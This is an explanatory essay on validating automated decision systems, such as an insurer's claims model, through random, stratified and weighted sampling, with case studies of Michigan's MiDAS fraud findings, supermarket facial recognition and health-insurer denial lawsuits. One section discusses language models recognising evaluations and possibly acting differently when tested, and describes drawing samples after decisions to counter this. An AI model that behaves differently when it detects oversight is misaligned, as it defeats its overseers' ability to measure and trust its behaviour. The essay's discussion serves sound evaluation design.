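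The 85% figure is the share of fraud accusations that the agency withdrew. The agency reviewed only findings of fraud, so the figure doesn't measure fraud that MiDAS missed. The agency's reviewers asked whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether the claimant had tried to commit fraud. In most of the reversed cases, they concluded that the claimant had been overpaid, as suspected, but hadn't intended to cheat.

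Some reversals also depended on facts that the agency did not have when it made the finding. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. New or late information accounted for 22.5% of them. Another 72% arose because the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which could make it look as if someone had worked during weeks of unemployment. After the US Department of Labor disallowed this practice, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Employers were often reluctant to do so, and a few people who had committed fraud may therefore have had their findings reversed.

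Even with these qualifications, a random sample of ten findings would have been enough to show the agency that it should stop. If 85% of the findings were wrong, such a sample would have contained at least five wrong ones 99.9% of the time. Five wrong findings in ten would rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 22%.

The agency did have warnings that its system might be finding too much fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), a later opinion in the same case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, records testimony from the manager who led the project. He said he and a colleague had looked into an alleged tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud and found no such tendency. The agency's director eventually switched off the automatic findings because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

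### Why the sample has to be random

All these calculations assume that every decision had the same chance of being reviewed, or at least a known chance. A larger sample doesn't correct for biased selection. If all of Michigan's first 22,427 reviewed cases were among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest. The first batch would then have overstated the error rate by about eight percentage points, despite containing more than half the cases. A random sample of 300 would usually have come within four points. The agency may also have changed how it judged cases between the two stages, which would be another reason not to treat the first batch as typical.

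Appeals would have been no more reliable. In 2015, the agency took thousands of cases back from the appeals system for its staff to check. The staff upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of the first 7,328, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). By contrast, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reports that administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016. Neither figure estimates the error rate of the automated findings, because claimants chose which cases to contest and many of the judges' cases did not involve fraud.

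The formula still works if one misread rule causes thousands of identical errors, provided examiners draw each claim separately and at random from all the claims the model has decided. It multiplies the chances for separate decisions, which is valid here because the randomness comes from the draw. The formula would fail if examiners instead reviewed every claim from three randomly chosen days. A storm on one of those days could fill the sample with nearly identical claims, and 300 reviews might then contain little more information than a few dozen.

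### Whether next month's claims will be similar

Even a perfect random sample describes only the set of decisions it came from. If the hypothetical insurer takes its sample in January, it will see many skiing injuries and few hurricane cancellations, so an upper bound of 5% on the error rate for January's claims does not apply to September's.

The insurer could spread its reviews over a year to cover every season, but that would delay the model's savings by a year. A reasonable compromise would be to add older claims from other seasons and keep sampling after release. Continued sampling is necessary anyway, because a sample drawn before release can't include later claims.

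### Whether the model knows it is being tested

The last assumption is that the system treats reviewed and unreviewed cases alike. This was not a concern with bolts, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as old dates, invented names or instructions that appear only in test software.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. This is evidence that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they make different decisions when they recognise one. A company can't easily rule out such a change by asking the model, since the model's answer may be no more reliable than its other explanations.

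Drawing the sample after the model has made its decisions removes much of the problem. Suppose the insurer lets the model decide a month's live claims, stores the decisions so that nobody can alter them, and only then uses a random number generator to choose 300 for review. Nothing distinguished those claims from the others when the model decided them, because nobody yet knew which ones the examiners would see. This also prevents employees from tidying up the chosen files in advance.

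Choosing the sample late works best for decisions that have already taken effect. In silent running, the model might detect that the whole month is a test because its payments never go through. Choosing the sample late would not help then, because every claim in the pool would be affected in the same way. The insurer can reduce this risk by giving the model the same instructions, data and apparent responses as in real use. It can also compare the error rate from silent running with the rate in a second random sample drawn soon after release. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the insurer should rely on the second and find out why.

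## Finding errors that are rare or serious

A random sample contains roughly the same mix of claims as the model's whole workload, so it is a fair way to estimate the overall error rate but a weak way to find errors that are rare and expensive. Suppose that 200 of the invented insurer's 200,000 claims a year concern medical evacuations, and that the model decides 50 of them wrongly at a cost of $20,000 each. Those 50 errors would cost $1 million a year, more than half of the $1.6 million that the model saves. Yet a random sample of 300 claims has a 74% chance of containing no evacuations and a 93% chance of containing none of the 50 errors.

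To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of these errors, the insurer would need to review a random sample of about 11,600 claims, at a cost of roughly $175,000. Reviewing all 200 evacuation claims would cost $3,000. A month of silent running would include only about 17 of them, so the insurer would have to replay closed claims to get the rest.

### Sampling refusals and approvals separately

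Stratified sampling divides decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The insurer can define the groups by anything it knows before the review, such as the type of claim, the amount claimed, or whether the model approved or refused the claim.

Suppose the model refuses 10% of claims and approves 90%. It gets 22% of the refusals wrong but only 2% of the approvals. Its overall error rate is

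0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2% = 4%,

the same as the staff's. But more than one in five of the customers it turns away should have been paid, which amounts to 4,400 wrong refusals a year.

A random sample of 300 claims would include only about 30 refusals. If seven of those were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among refusals would run from 10% to 42%. The insurer would know that the model had a problem with refusals, but not whether it was moderate or severe.

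The table compares three ways to divide the same 300 reviews. The margins of error are in percentage points, at 95% confidence.

| Refusals reviewed | Approvals reviewed | Margin for refusals | Margin for approvals | Margin overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (random sample) | 270 | ±14.8 | ±1.7 | ±2.2 |
| 74 | 226 | ±9.4 | ±1.8 | ±1.9 |
| 150 | 150 | ±6.6 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 |

The 95% margin of error for a group with error rate p and n reviews is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula is only a rough approximation for approvals, because a sample of 150 would contain about three errors.

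Splitting the reviews evenly between approvals and refusals reduces the margin of error for refusals by more than half and barely changes the overall margin. The figure for approvals becomes slightly less precise.

Reviewing 74 refusals and 226 approvals gives the most precise overall figure. The insurer finds this split by multiplying each group's share of claims by √(p(1 − p)), which measures how much individual decisions in the group vary. The results are 0.041 for refusals and 0.126 for approvals, so approvals should get about three times as many reviews. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) instead gives a formula for estimating every group well, with larger groups counting for more. Under that formula, the insurer would review 149 refusals and 151 approvals.

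Both formulas require error rates that the insurer doesn't know until it has reviewed some claims. An even split doesn't require them, and it seems the best choice for this insurer because wrong refusals do the most harm to individual customers. The insurer should avoid creating too many groups. If it divided claims into ten types and then split each type into refusals and approvals, 300 reviews would provide only 15 per group.

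### Sampling by suspicion

The insurer can also vary the chance of review from claim to claim, making it higher where the model seems more likely to be wrong. Signs of a possible error might include a large payment, a badly scanned document, a low score from an automated grader, or different answers when the model processes the same claim twice.

Suppose that 10,000 of the 200,000 claims look suspicious, and the model gets 3,000 (30%) of them wrong. It also gets 5,000 of the 190,000 ordinary-looking claims wrong. The insurer gives each suspicious claim a 1 in 50 chance of review and each ordinary claim a 1 in 1,900 chance. On average, examiners review 200 suspicious claims and find 60 errors, and review 100 ordinary claims and find between two and three errors.

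Dividing the errors by the number of reviews would give an error rate of 21%, five times the true rate of 4%. A manager who made this mistake would reject a model that was as good as the staff. To avoid it, the insurer must weight each error by the inverse of that claim's chance of selection. An error in a suspicious claim stands for 50 errors, and one in an ordinary claim stands for 1,900:

estimated error rate = (sum of 1/chance of selection, over all errors found) / (number of claims)

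With the average results above, the weighted errors total 3,000 + 5,000 = 8,000, or 4% of claims. The same correction applies to stratified samples. An even split of 150 refusals and 150 approvals would contain about 36 errors, so an insurer that forgot the weights would report an error rate of 12%.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, found this bias in an image recognition experiment. When they chose images the model was uncertain about and left out the weights, they clearly overestimated its errors. If examiners instead prefer claims that are quick to check, and those are also easier for the model, the unweighted estimate of errors will be too low.

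Weighting corrects the bias but can make the estimate less precise. In the insurer's example, one additional error among the ordinary claims would raise the estimated error rate by almost a percentage point. The overall margin of error would be about ±3.0 points, compared with ±2.2 for a simple random sample of the same size. However, the insurer would find about 63 errors instead of 12, which is useful for fixing the model. If it cared only about the overall error rate, it should review about 39 suspicious claims and 261 ordinary ones.

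The insurer must also record each claim's chance of selection when it draws the sample, and every chance must be above zero. Kossen and colleagues give every case a minimum chance, which also keeps a few cases from getting very large weights.

### Letting early results guide later reviews

In adaptive selection, examiners' findings in the first cases affect which cases they review next. Kossen et al. and Ji et al. developed two influential versions for testing machine-learning models, though both cite related work from 2010.

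Ji and colleagues designed their method for opaque models. Suppose the insurer wants to find the type of claim on which its model does worst. For each type, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible error rates, which starts out broad and narrows as reviews come in. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Draw one plausible error rate at random from each type's distribution.
2. Choose the type with the highest draw.
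3. Review one randomly chosen claim of that type.
4. Update that type's distribution with the result.

For example, suppose examiners have found one error in ten luggage claims and three in ten missed-connection claims. If the insurer began by treating every error rate as equally likely, its distributions for the two rates would now centre on about 17% and 33%. The next review would usually go to a missed-connection claim, but about 16% of the time to a luggage claim, because ten reviews of each type are too few to be sure which has the higher error rate.

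In tests on standard image and text collections, this method often found the worst category with far fewer human labels than random selection. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image categories, it needed labels for 9.3% of the test set, while random selection needed 96.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it needed 24.9% instead of 81.1%. On DBpedia, a text collection with only 14 categories, it needed more labels than random selection, 11.6% instead of 8.0%. The benefit was usually small when Ji and colleagues estimated the accuracy of every category rather than just finding the worst one.

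Even the large savings might leave an insurer with too many reviews. The ImageNet test set contained 50,000 images, so labeling 9.3% of it still took about 4,650 labels. An insurer with ten types of claim has an easier search, but less to gain from a clever method. The error rates that come out of the search can also be misleading. If the first few decisions reviewed for a type of claim all happen to be correct, that type may get hardly any more reviews, and its estimated error rate may stay too low.

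Kossen and colleagues instead aim for a precise overall estimate. They use a second model to predict how badly the model being tested will do on each case, select cases at random with chances based on those predictions, and weight the results. They can retrain the second model as labels come in. For the same precision, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform random selection on two simpler image collections, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

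The choice of second model mattered. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, Kossen and colleagues used an ordinary neural network's own uncertainty to guide the selection, and the estimates were worse than with random selection. A random forest, a simpler model of a different kind, worked best. A model's uncertainty can't reveal errors it makes with high confidence, but a different model may expose them by producing a different answer. The insurer should therefore be wary of choosing claims by its model's confidence scores.

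If the insurer achieved the best of these savings, it could replace the 780-review acceptance test with about 195 reviews and save roughly $8,800. That might not cover the cost of building the second model. Adaptive selection makes more sense when each review is expensive, as with medical decisions, or when a company tests many models.

More recent research, including *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), combines choosing which cases to review with prediction-powered inference, which supplements human answers on a few cases with a machine's guesses about all of them. The reductions in labeling that Kossen and Ji report come from images and texts with known labels, so they are weak evidence about claims on which examiners may disagree.

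### What flagged cases cannot show

Many companies have people check only the cases that a system flags. This measures false alarms (unjustified flags) but not misses (cases the system should have flagged but didn't). If the invented insurer reviewed only its 10,000 suspicious claims, it could find at most 3,000 of the model's 8,000 errors, and its results wouldn't show that the other 5,000 existed.

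A supermarket trial in New Zealand shows how easily a company can mistake a low rate of false alarms for general accuracy. Twenty-five Foodstuffs North Island stores used facial recognition from February to September 2024 to look for people who had behaved violently or committed other serious offences there. The system compared each face with the store's watchlist and alerted staff to likely matches. Two trained employees were supposed to verify a match before anyone acted on it.

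The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the supermarket facial recognition system scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat scans of the same person, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. Staff approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). The inquiry attributed all nine mistakes to human error. It found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act and had reduced harmful behaviour, but advised some caution about the results, partly because the technology lacked training data from New Zealand's population.

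Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) claims that the company was right more than 98% of the time, citing the 1,742 alerts. But staff approached only about half of the people who set off alerts. Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation, objected that nobody knows how many of the other alerts were wrong, and that the company should divide its mistakes by the number of approaches. That gives an error rate of about 1% (nine mistakes in about 870 approaches), twice the rate per alert.

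Nine may also be an undercount. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil-liberties group, Sagen points out that the inquiry's full report lists another 104 cases where stores kept unclear or incomplete notes. Sagen counts these as potential failures. That is a fair criticism of the record-keeping, but an incomplete note doesn't mean that staff approached the wrong person.

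This dispute is only about false alarms. The alerts don't show how often someone on a watchlist walked in unnoticed. The 1,208 confirmed matches would imply about 130 misses if the system recognised 90% of such visits and about 1,208 if it recognised only half, but the number of alerts would be the same in either case. The Michigan agency's review of its fraud findings had the same limitation.

A company that sees only false alarms may also adjust its system in a way that causes more misses. The stores still use facial recognition and have raised the score required for an alert from 90% to 93%, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). This should spare some innocent shoppers an unpleasant encounter, and that benefit may well be worth a few more misses. But the company can't judge this trade-off from its alerts, because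 they would show the fall in false alarms but not the rise in misses.

### Sampling what the system discarded

Lawyers who use software to search for documents have a remedy for this problem. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and nobody reads most of the documents that the software rates as irrelevant. To check for misses, lawyers draw a random sample from the documents rated irrelevant and count the relevant ones in it. *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal evidence, calls this an elusion test and describes it as joining or even displacing older methods of validation.

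The hypothetical insurer could apply the same test to its 190,000 ordinary claims. A random sample of 300 would contain about eight errors, which suggests about 5,000 among all of them. The insurer would then know that the claims it treats as suspicious contain only 3,000 of the 8,000 errors, or 38%.

Even a low error rate can mean many errors if the discarded pile is large. If all 300 sampled claims were correct, the upper bound of 1% would still allow up to 1,900 errors among the 190,000 claims. The insurer therefore needs to compare the estimated number of errors it misses with the number it catches. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for legal software, offers lawyers a choice between sampling only the discarded pile and drawing a wider sample to also estimate what share of the relevant documents the search found. It notes that government regulators often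 request this share.

Examiners may also look less carefully if they know that every case comes from the discarded pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists this among the sources of bias in legal review. The insurer can guard against this by mixing suspicious and ordinary claims without telling examiners which are which.

The supermarkets cannot sample their discarded cases, because within 60 seconds the system permanently deletes any image that doesn't match the watchlist. This protects the privacy of millions of shoppers, and keeping images of their faces just to count misses would be hard to justify. Stores could instead measure misses by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

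The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used this approach to test a different system. It ran the software on video from 2022 in which 401 volunteers walked through crowds past police cameras. At a setting that police have used, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their passes, with a range of 84% to 93% depending on the place and day. The organisers had told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, so the software might miss a larger share of people who are trying to avoid it.

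### Hunting for failures

Examiners can also invent difficult cases to find out what makes a model fail. For the insurer, these might include a claim with two conflicting medical certificates, a hospital bill in an unusual currency, or a trip that crosses the date line. Inventing cases is a good way to find faults that rarely appear in real claims, but it can't produce an error rate.

Suppose the insurer's examiners invent 200 difficult claims and the model gets 60 of them wrong. The 30% error rate applies only to those 200 claims. The same model might have failed on 60% of claims invented by more imaginative examiners, or 5% of those invented by less imaginative ones. Weighting can't correct the figure, because the invented claims had no known chance of turning up in the insurer's real work. An unsuccessful search doesn't show that failures are rare either, because the examiners may not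 have tried the kinds of claims the model gets wrong.

The volunteers in the facial-recognition test were also planted cases, but the organisers meant them to resemble ordinary passers-by, so the 11% is a reasonable estimate for similar people in similar conditions. The insurer could likewise plant realistic claims whose correct answers it already knows, though the accuracy of the resulting error rate would depend on how closely those claims resemble real ones.

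When the hunt uncovers a kind of error, the insurer can estimate how often it occurs by reviewing real claims of the same kind. Suppose examiners find that the model sometimes reads 03/04 as March 4 when a foreign doctor meant April 3, and refuses the claim because the certificate seems to have the wrong date. The insurer searches its files and finds 3,000 claims a year with ambiguous dates. Examiners review a random 100 of them and find that the model decided 15 wrongly because of the date. The best estimate is 450 such errors a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 260 to 700. At $300 each, 450 errors would cost $135,000 a year, and the insurer can decide whether to fix the model or send these claims to staff.

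If the search finds no real claims of that kind, the insurer should hesitate to reject the model because it failed on an invented one. But a failure that would endanger a customer's life may still justify a safeguard, since such a claim could arrive next year.

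## How far the reviewers can be trusted

A random sample gives the right error rate only if the examiners judge the sampled decisions correctly. Examiners are inconsistent, and a good model can look bad because the same claim can get different verdicts from different people, or from one person on different days. They also tend to go along with the model's answer when they can see it, which makes a bad model look good.

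### How much professionals disagree

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. The book describes a "noise audit" at an insurance company. The company made up cases that were routine but expensive, according to Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). Several dozen underwriters, the employees who set premiums, priced the same cases. The audit compared two underwriters by dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. By this measure, premiums of $200 and $400, an example from Jason Collins's blog, differ by two-thirds.

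Kahneman also asked the company's executives how large a difference they expected. Most expected about 10%, he told the economist Steve Levitt in a 2021 interview. *How noisy is your company* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the actual median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters deciding what to pay on identical claims. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives from various industries the same question, the median answer was again 10%.

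These figures come from one company and concern amounts of money, which leave more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question under a written policy. But travel insurers decide amounts too. On a claim worth about $1,000, a 43% difference could mean that one adjuster pays $785 and another $1,215. If the invented insurer counted any payment more than $100 from the examiner's figure as an error, both adjusters would mark a model wrong for paying $1,000, the average of their answers. The insurer should therefore find out how far its examiners differ before it decides how large a discrepancy to tolerate.

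Some examiners are also consistently stricter than others. If a strict examiner reviewed all the model's refusals and a lenient one all its approvals, the difference between the examiners would look like a difference between the model's refusals and its approvals. Assigning claims to examiners at random prevents this. To check whether examiners contradict themselves, the insurer can give them a few of the same claims again some weeks later without telling them. strategy+business notes that fingerprint examiners sometimes change their opinions when they see the same prints again.

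In a review of *Noise* for Econlib, Arnold Kling concludes that computers will take over more such work, because reducing noise amounts to asking people to behave like machines. He may be right about consistency, but a model with no noise can still misread the policy the same way every time. The insurer still needs people to check whether the model's answers are correct, and it needs to know how good those people are at checking.

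### Agreement beyond chance

A noise audit doesn't require knowing the right answers because, as Collins points out, two inconsistent decisions can't both be right. For verdicts of "right" or "wrong", the simplest measure is the share of cases on which two examiners agree, but this is misleading when errors are rare. Two examiners who each marked a random 5% of decisions wrong without reading the files would agree about 90% of the time, because they would both pass nearly everything.

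Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect. The usual version, Cohen's kappa, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two of the invented insurer's examiners independently review the same 300 decisions. A chance-corrected measure of their agreement equals 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| | Second examiner: wrong | Second examiner: right | Total |
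|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner: wrong | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| First examiner: right | 8 | 277 | 285 |
| Total | 15 | 285 | 300 |

The two examiners agree on 284 of the 300 decisions, or 94.7%. Each marks 5% of decisions wrong, so they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% by chance alone. Kappa is therefore (94.7 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.44. The table also shows that they agree on only seven of the 23 decisions that at least one of them marked wrong.

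Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on the examiners' skill, so the insurer can't compare it across samples with very different error rates. Two examiners who each catch 75% of wrong decisions and pass 98% of right ones would have a kappa of about 0.44 if the model erred 4% of the time, as in the table. If half the model's decisions were wrong, they would have a kappa of 0.56, even though they would agree on only 79% of cases.

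High agreement doesn't prove the examiners are right. If the insurer's training manual misstates the rule on missed connections, everyone who learned from it will agree on the wrong answer.

### Deferring to the model

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's answer without checking it properly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews evidence of it among both professionals and laypeople. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. Neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the computer's answer remove the bias. Explanations sometimes lead people to trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations have nothing to do with how the software works.

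People also reject good advice. US judges regularly override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, which has raised detention rates. But staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Much of this research concerns risk scores, which predict what someone will do, so it is a weaker guide to how well an examiner with the policy wording at hand will spot a claim that the model should have paid.

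Even so, moderate deference could ruin a validation. Suppose the invented insurer's examiners see the model's answer first, and so catch only 40% of its wrong decisions and object to only 0.5% of its right ones. A model that erred in 10% of claims would then appear to err in about 4.5%, close to the staff's error rate of 4%. The insurer might well accept the model, which would leave the insurer and its customers together $2 million a year worse off.

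### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Two lawsuits against American health insurers concern reviewers who allegedly had little chance to disagree with the software. One, against Cigna, alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at a reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article by a critic of the insurers. Cigna was still fighting the case in late September 2026.

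A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each denial could sign 3,000 an hour, but has no time to open a patient's file. The denials could still be right. If every claim in a batch was for the same excluded test, one careful check of the rule could justify denying them all. But the evidence for the denials would then come from that check, and the doctor's signature on each claim would add nothing to it.

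### nH Predict and its appeals

The other lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database and projects how many days of care the patient should need. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, staff could have met it only by keeping a stay projected at 20 days to less than five hours above or below that figure. If it applied to an average, they could have given one patient more days only by giving others fewer. Either way, a stay that matched the projection would be poor evidence that anyone had independently judged the projection to be right.

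The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the surviving claims depend on the plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. UnitedHealth disputes that it uses the nH Predict program to make coverage determinations, and called this a "faulty premise" when it objected to naming the program's developers. The court ordered it to name them but put off deciding how UnitedHealth uses the program.

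The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the program rather than the company that ran it, or which of the extra denials were wrong. More useful evidence may come from the documents that UnitedHealth must now hand over, including those showing how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board assessed nH Predict. The plaintiffs will not get the program's source code or data, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota did not consider relevant to a breach of contract.

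A ruling on the main dispute is probably more than a year away. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. These dates may slip, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended one deadline in its September 1 *Scheduling Order* (2026) and asked both sides to propose changes to the others. UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three days later.

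The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm had a "90% error rate", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. That number is the share of appealed denials that ended in a reversal. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so out of every 100,000 denials, about 200 led to an appeal and 180 to a reversal. The error rate among all denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

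Where the true figure falls between these extremes depends on who appeals. Suppose appeals always reach the right result. If patients with a wrongful denial were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, about 90% of all denials would be wrong. If they were ten times as likely to appeal, the figure would be 47%, and if they were 100 times as likely, 8%. They could also be less likely to appeal, because the patients who most need care may be too ill to do so. And appeals don't always reach the right result. The patient may send in new records, or the insurer may decide a dispute isn't worth the trouble.

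The range narrows as more people appeal. Private Medicare plans, which cover older and disabled Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and the plans reversed more than 80% of those, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. So at least 10% or so of all denials were reversed. Federal investigators found that plans had reversed 97% of the denials that patients appealed in naviHealth's skilled-nursing cases. A figure like this gives a company good reason to suspect a serious problem. To learn how large it is, the company should have examiners review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Reviewing even 100 would give the error rate among those denials to within about ten percentage points.

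### Green's objection to human oversight

UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that people would make the decisions, and governments often rely on similar promises. Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made only by machines. Others call for officials to be able to override the software, or require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

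Green argues that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the appearance of oversight then legitimises software that an agency should have fixed or rejected. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The score was useless unless it changed a sentence, and when it did, its accuracy mattered and the judge's discretion did nothing to improve it. Oversight can also shift the blame to the people who use the software. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it.

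The argument seems strong against relying on a person to approve each live decision. It is weaker against validation by blind review, and Green's definition of human oversight covers only judgment "at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision". A blind examiner has no recommendation to defer to and no customer waiting. Missing a wrong refusal also does less harm in a sample, where it makes the estimate slightly off, than in live approval, where it leaves a customer unpaid. The company can correct the estimate if it knows how often examiners miss errors. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm with evidence before they adopt it, and a validated error rate could be part of that evidence.

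However, some of the criticism still applies. A company could use a passed test, as it could a human signature, to deflect questions about whether it should automate a decision at all. Green would also require public review of the agency's justification before the software goes into use, which an insurer's private test does not provide.

### Correcting for the examiners' mistakes

An examiner's sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions they mark as wrong, and their specificity is the share of right decisions they pass. Suppose the invented insurer's examiners have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%, and the model errs in 4% of claims. Among 10,000 claims, 400 decisions are wrong, and the examiners catch 300 of them. They also mark 2% of the 9,600 right decisions, or 192, as wrong. They therefore report 492 errors, a rate of 4.9%, and 39% of these are false alarms.

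If the insurer knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, that gives (0.0492 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0292/0.73, or 4%. Epidemiologists correct disease surveys in the same way when the test is imperfect. The table shows what these examiners would report for models of different quality.

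| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of reports that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 14% | 12.2% | 14% |

Reviewers' mistakes make good models look worse than they are and bad ones look better. The distortion is largest for the best models, because nearly all their decisions are right and reviewers can wrongly object to any of these. A flawless model would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 299 reviews without an objection. The veto on critical errors is therefore workable only if someone double-checks each alleged critical error before the insurer rejects the model.

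The false alarms also make the acceptance plan, which permits 40 errors in 780 reviews, too strict. A model as good as the staff would fail 5% of the time with perfect examiners, but about 35% of the time with these examiners unless the insurer adjusted the limit.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.73 also enlarges the random error. For 300 reviews, the 95% margin of error would be about ±3.4 percentage points instead of ±2.2, so 300 reviews by these examiners provide about as much information as 131 by perfect ones. This assumes the insurer knows the examiners' accuracy exactly. If it assumed a specificity of 98% when the truth was 97%, the examiners would report 5.9% and the formula would correct this to 5.3%, although the model's true rate was 4%.

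No formula can correct for an examiner who agrees with every decision. Such an examiner has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the reported error rate is zero however often the model is wrong, and the correction formula divides zero by zero.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Blind review is the cheapest safeguard and probably the most important. It requires examiners to make the whole decision themselves, but the hypothetical insurer's $15 already pays for a careful review. The examiner may still miss something the model detected, such as a second receipt. To allow for this, the insurer can record the blind decision, then show the examiner the model's answer and record any change separately.

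People may resist blind review because it exposes disagreement. Kahneman told Levitt about a university where one person graded each applicant's essay and passed it to a colleague with the grade on the front page. A psychologist suggested writing the grade on the back. The staff replied that they had stopped doing that because there was too much disagreement.

A second safeguard is to have two examiners review every claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements. If each examiner has the accuracy assumed above and their mistakes are unrelated, this raises sensitivity from 75% to 84% and specificity from 98% to 99.9%. Reviewing 300 claims this way would cost about $9,240 instead of $4,500. For a similar sum, the insurer could have single examiners review 600 claims and apply the formula, which would give an equally precise estimate if the insurer knew the examiners' accuracy. Double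 review is better if the insurer doesn't know their accuracy, and it also produces a list of errors that the insurer can mostly trust when fixing the model.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two judging independently. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony recommends collecting people's judgments separately before combining them, because a group that discusses a question tends to converge on the first speaker's answer, especially if that speaker is the boss. Collecting judgments separately doesn't help if both reviewers have learned the same mistake.

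Rechecking only the decisions that the first examiner marked wrong would save money but underestimate the model's error rate. It would remove nearly all the false alarms but none of the first examiner's misses, so a 4% error rate would appear to be 2.9%. For 300 claims, it would take about 23 extra reviews, including those by the third examiner, and cost about $340. The insurer could still use this method if it also rechecked a random sample of the decisions that the first examiner passed.

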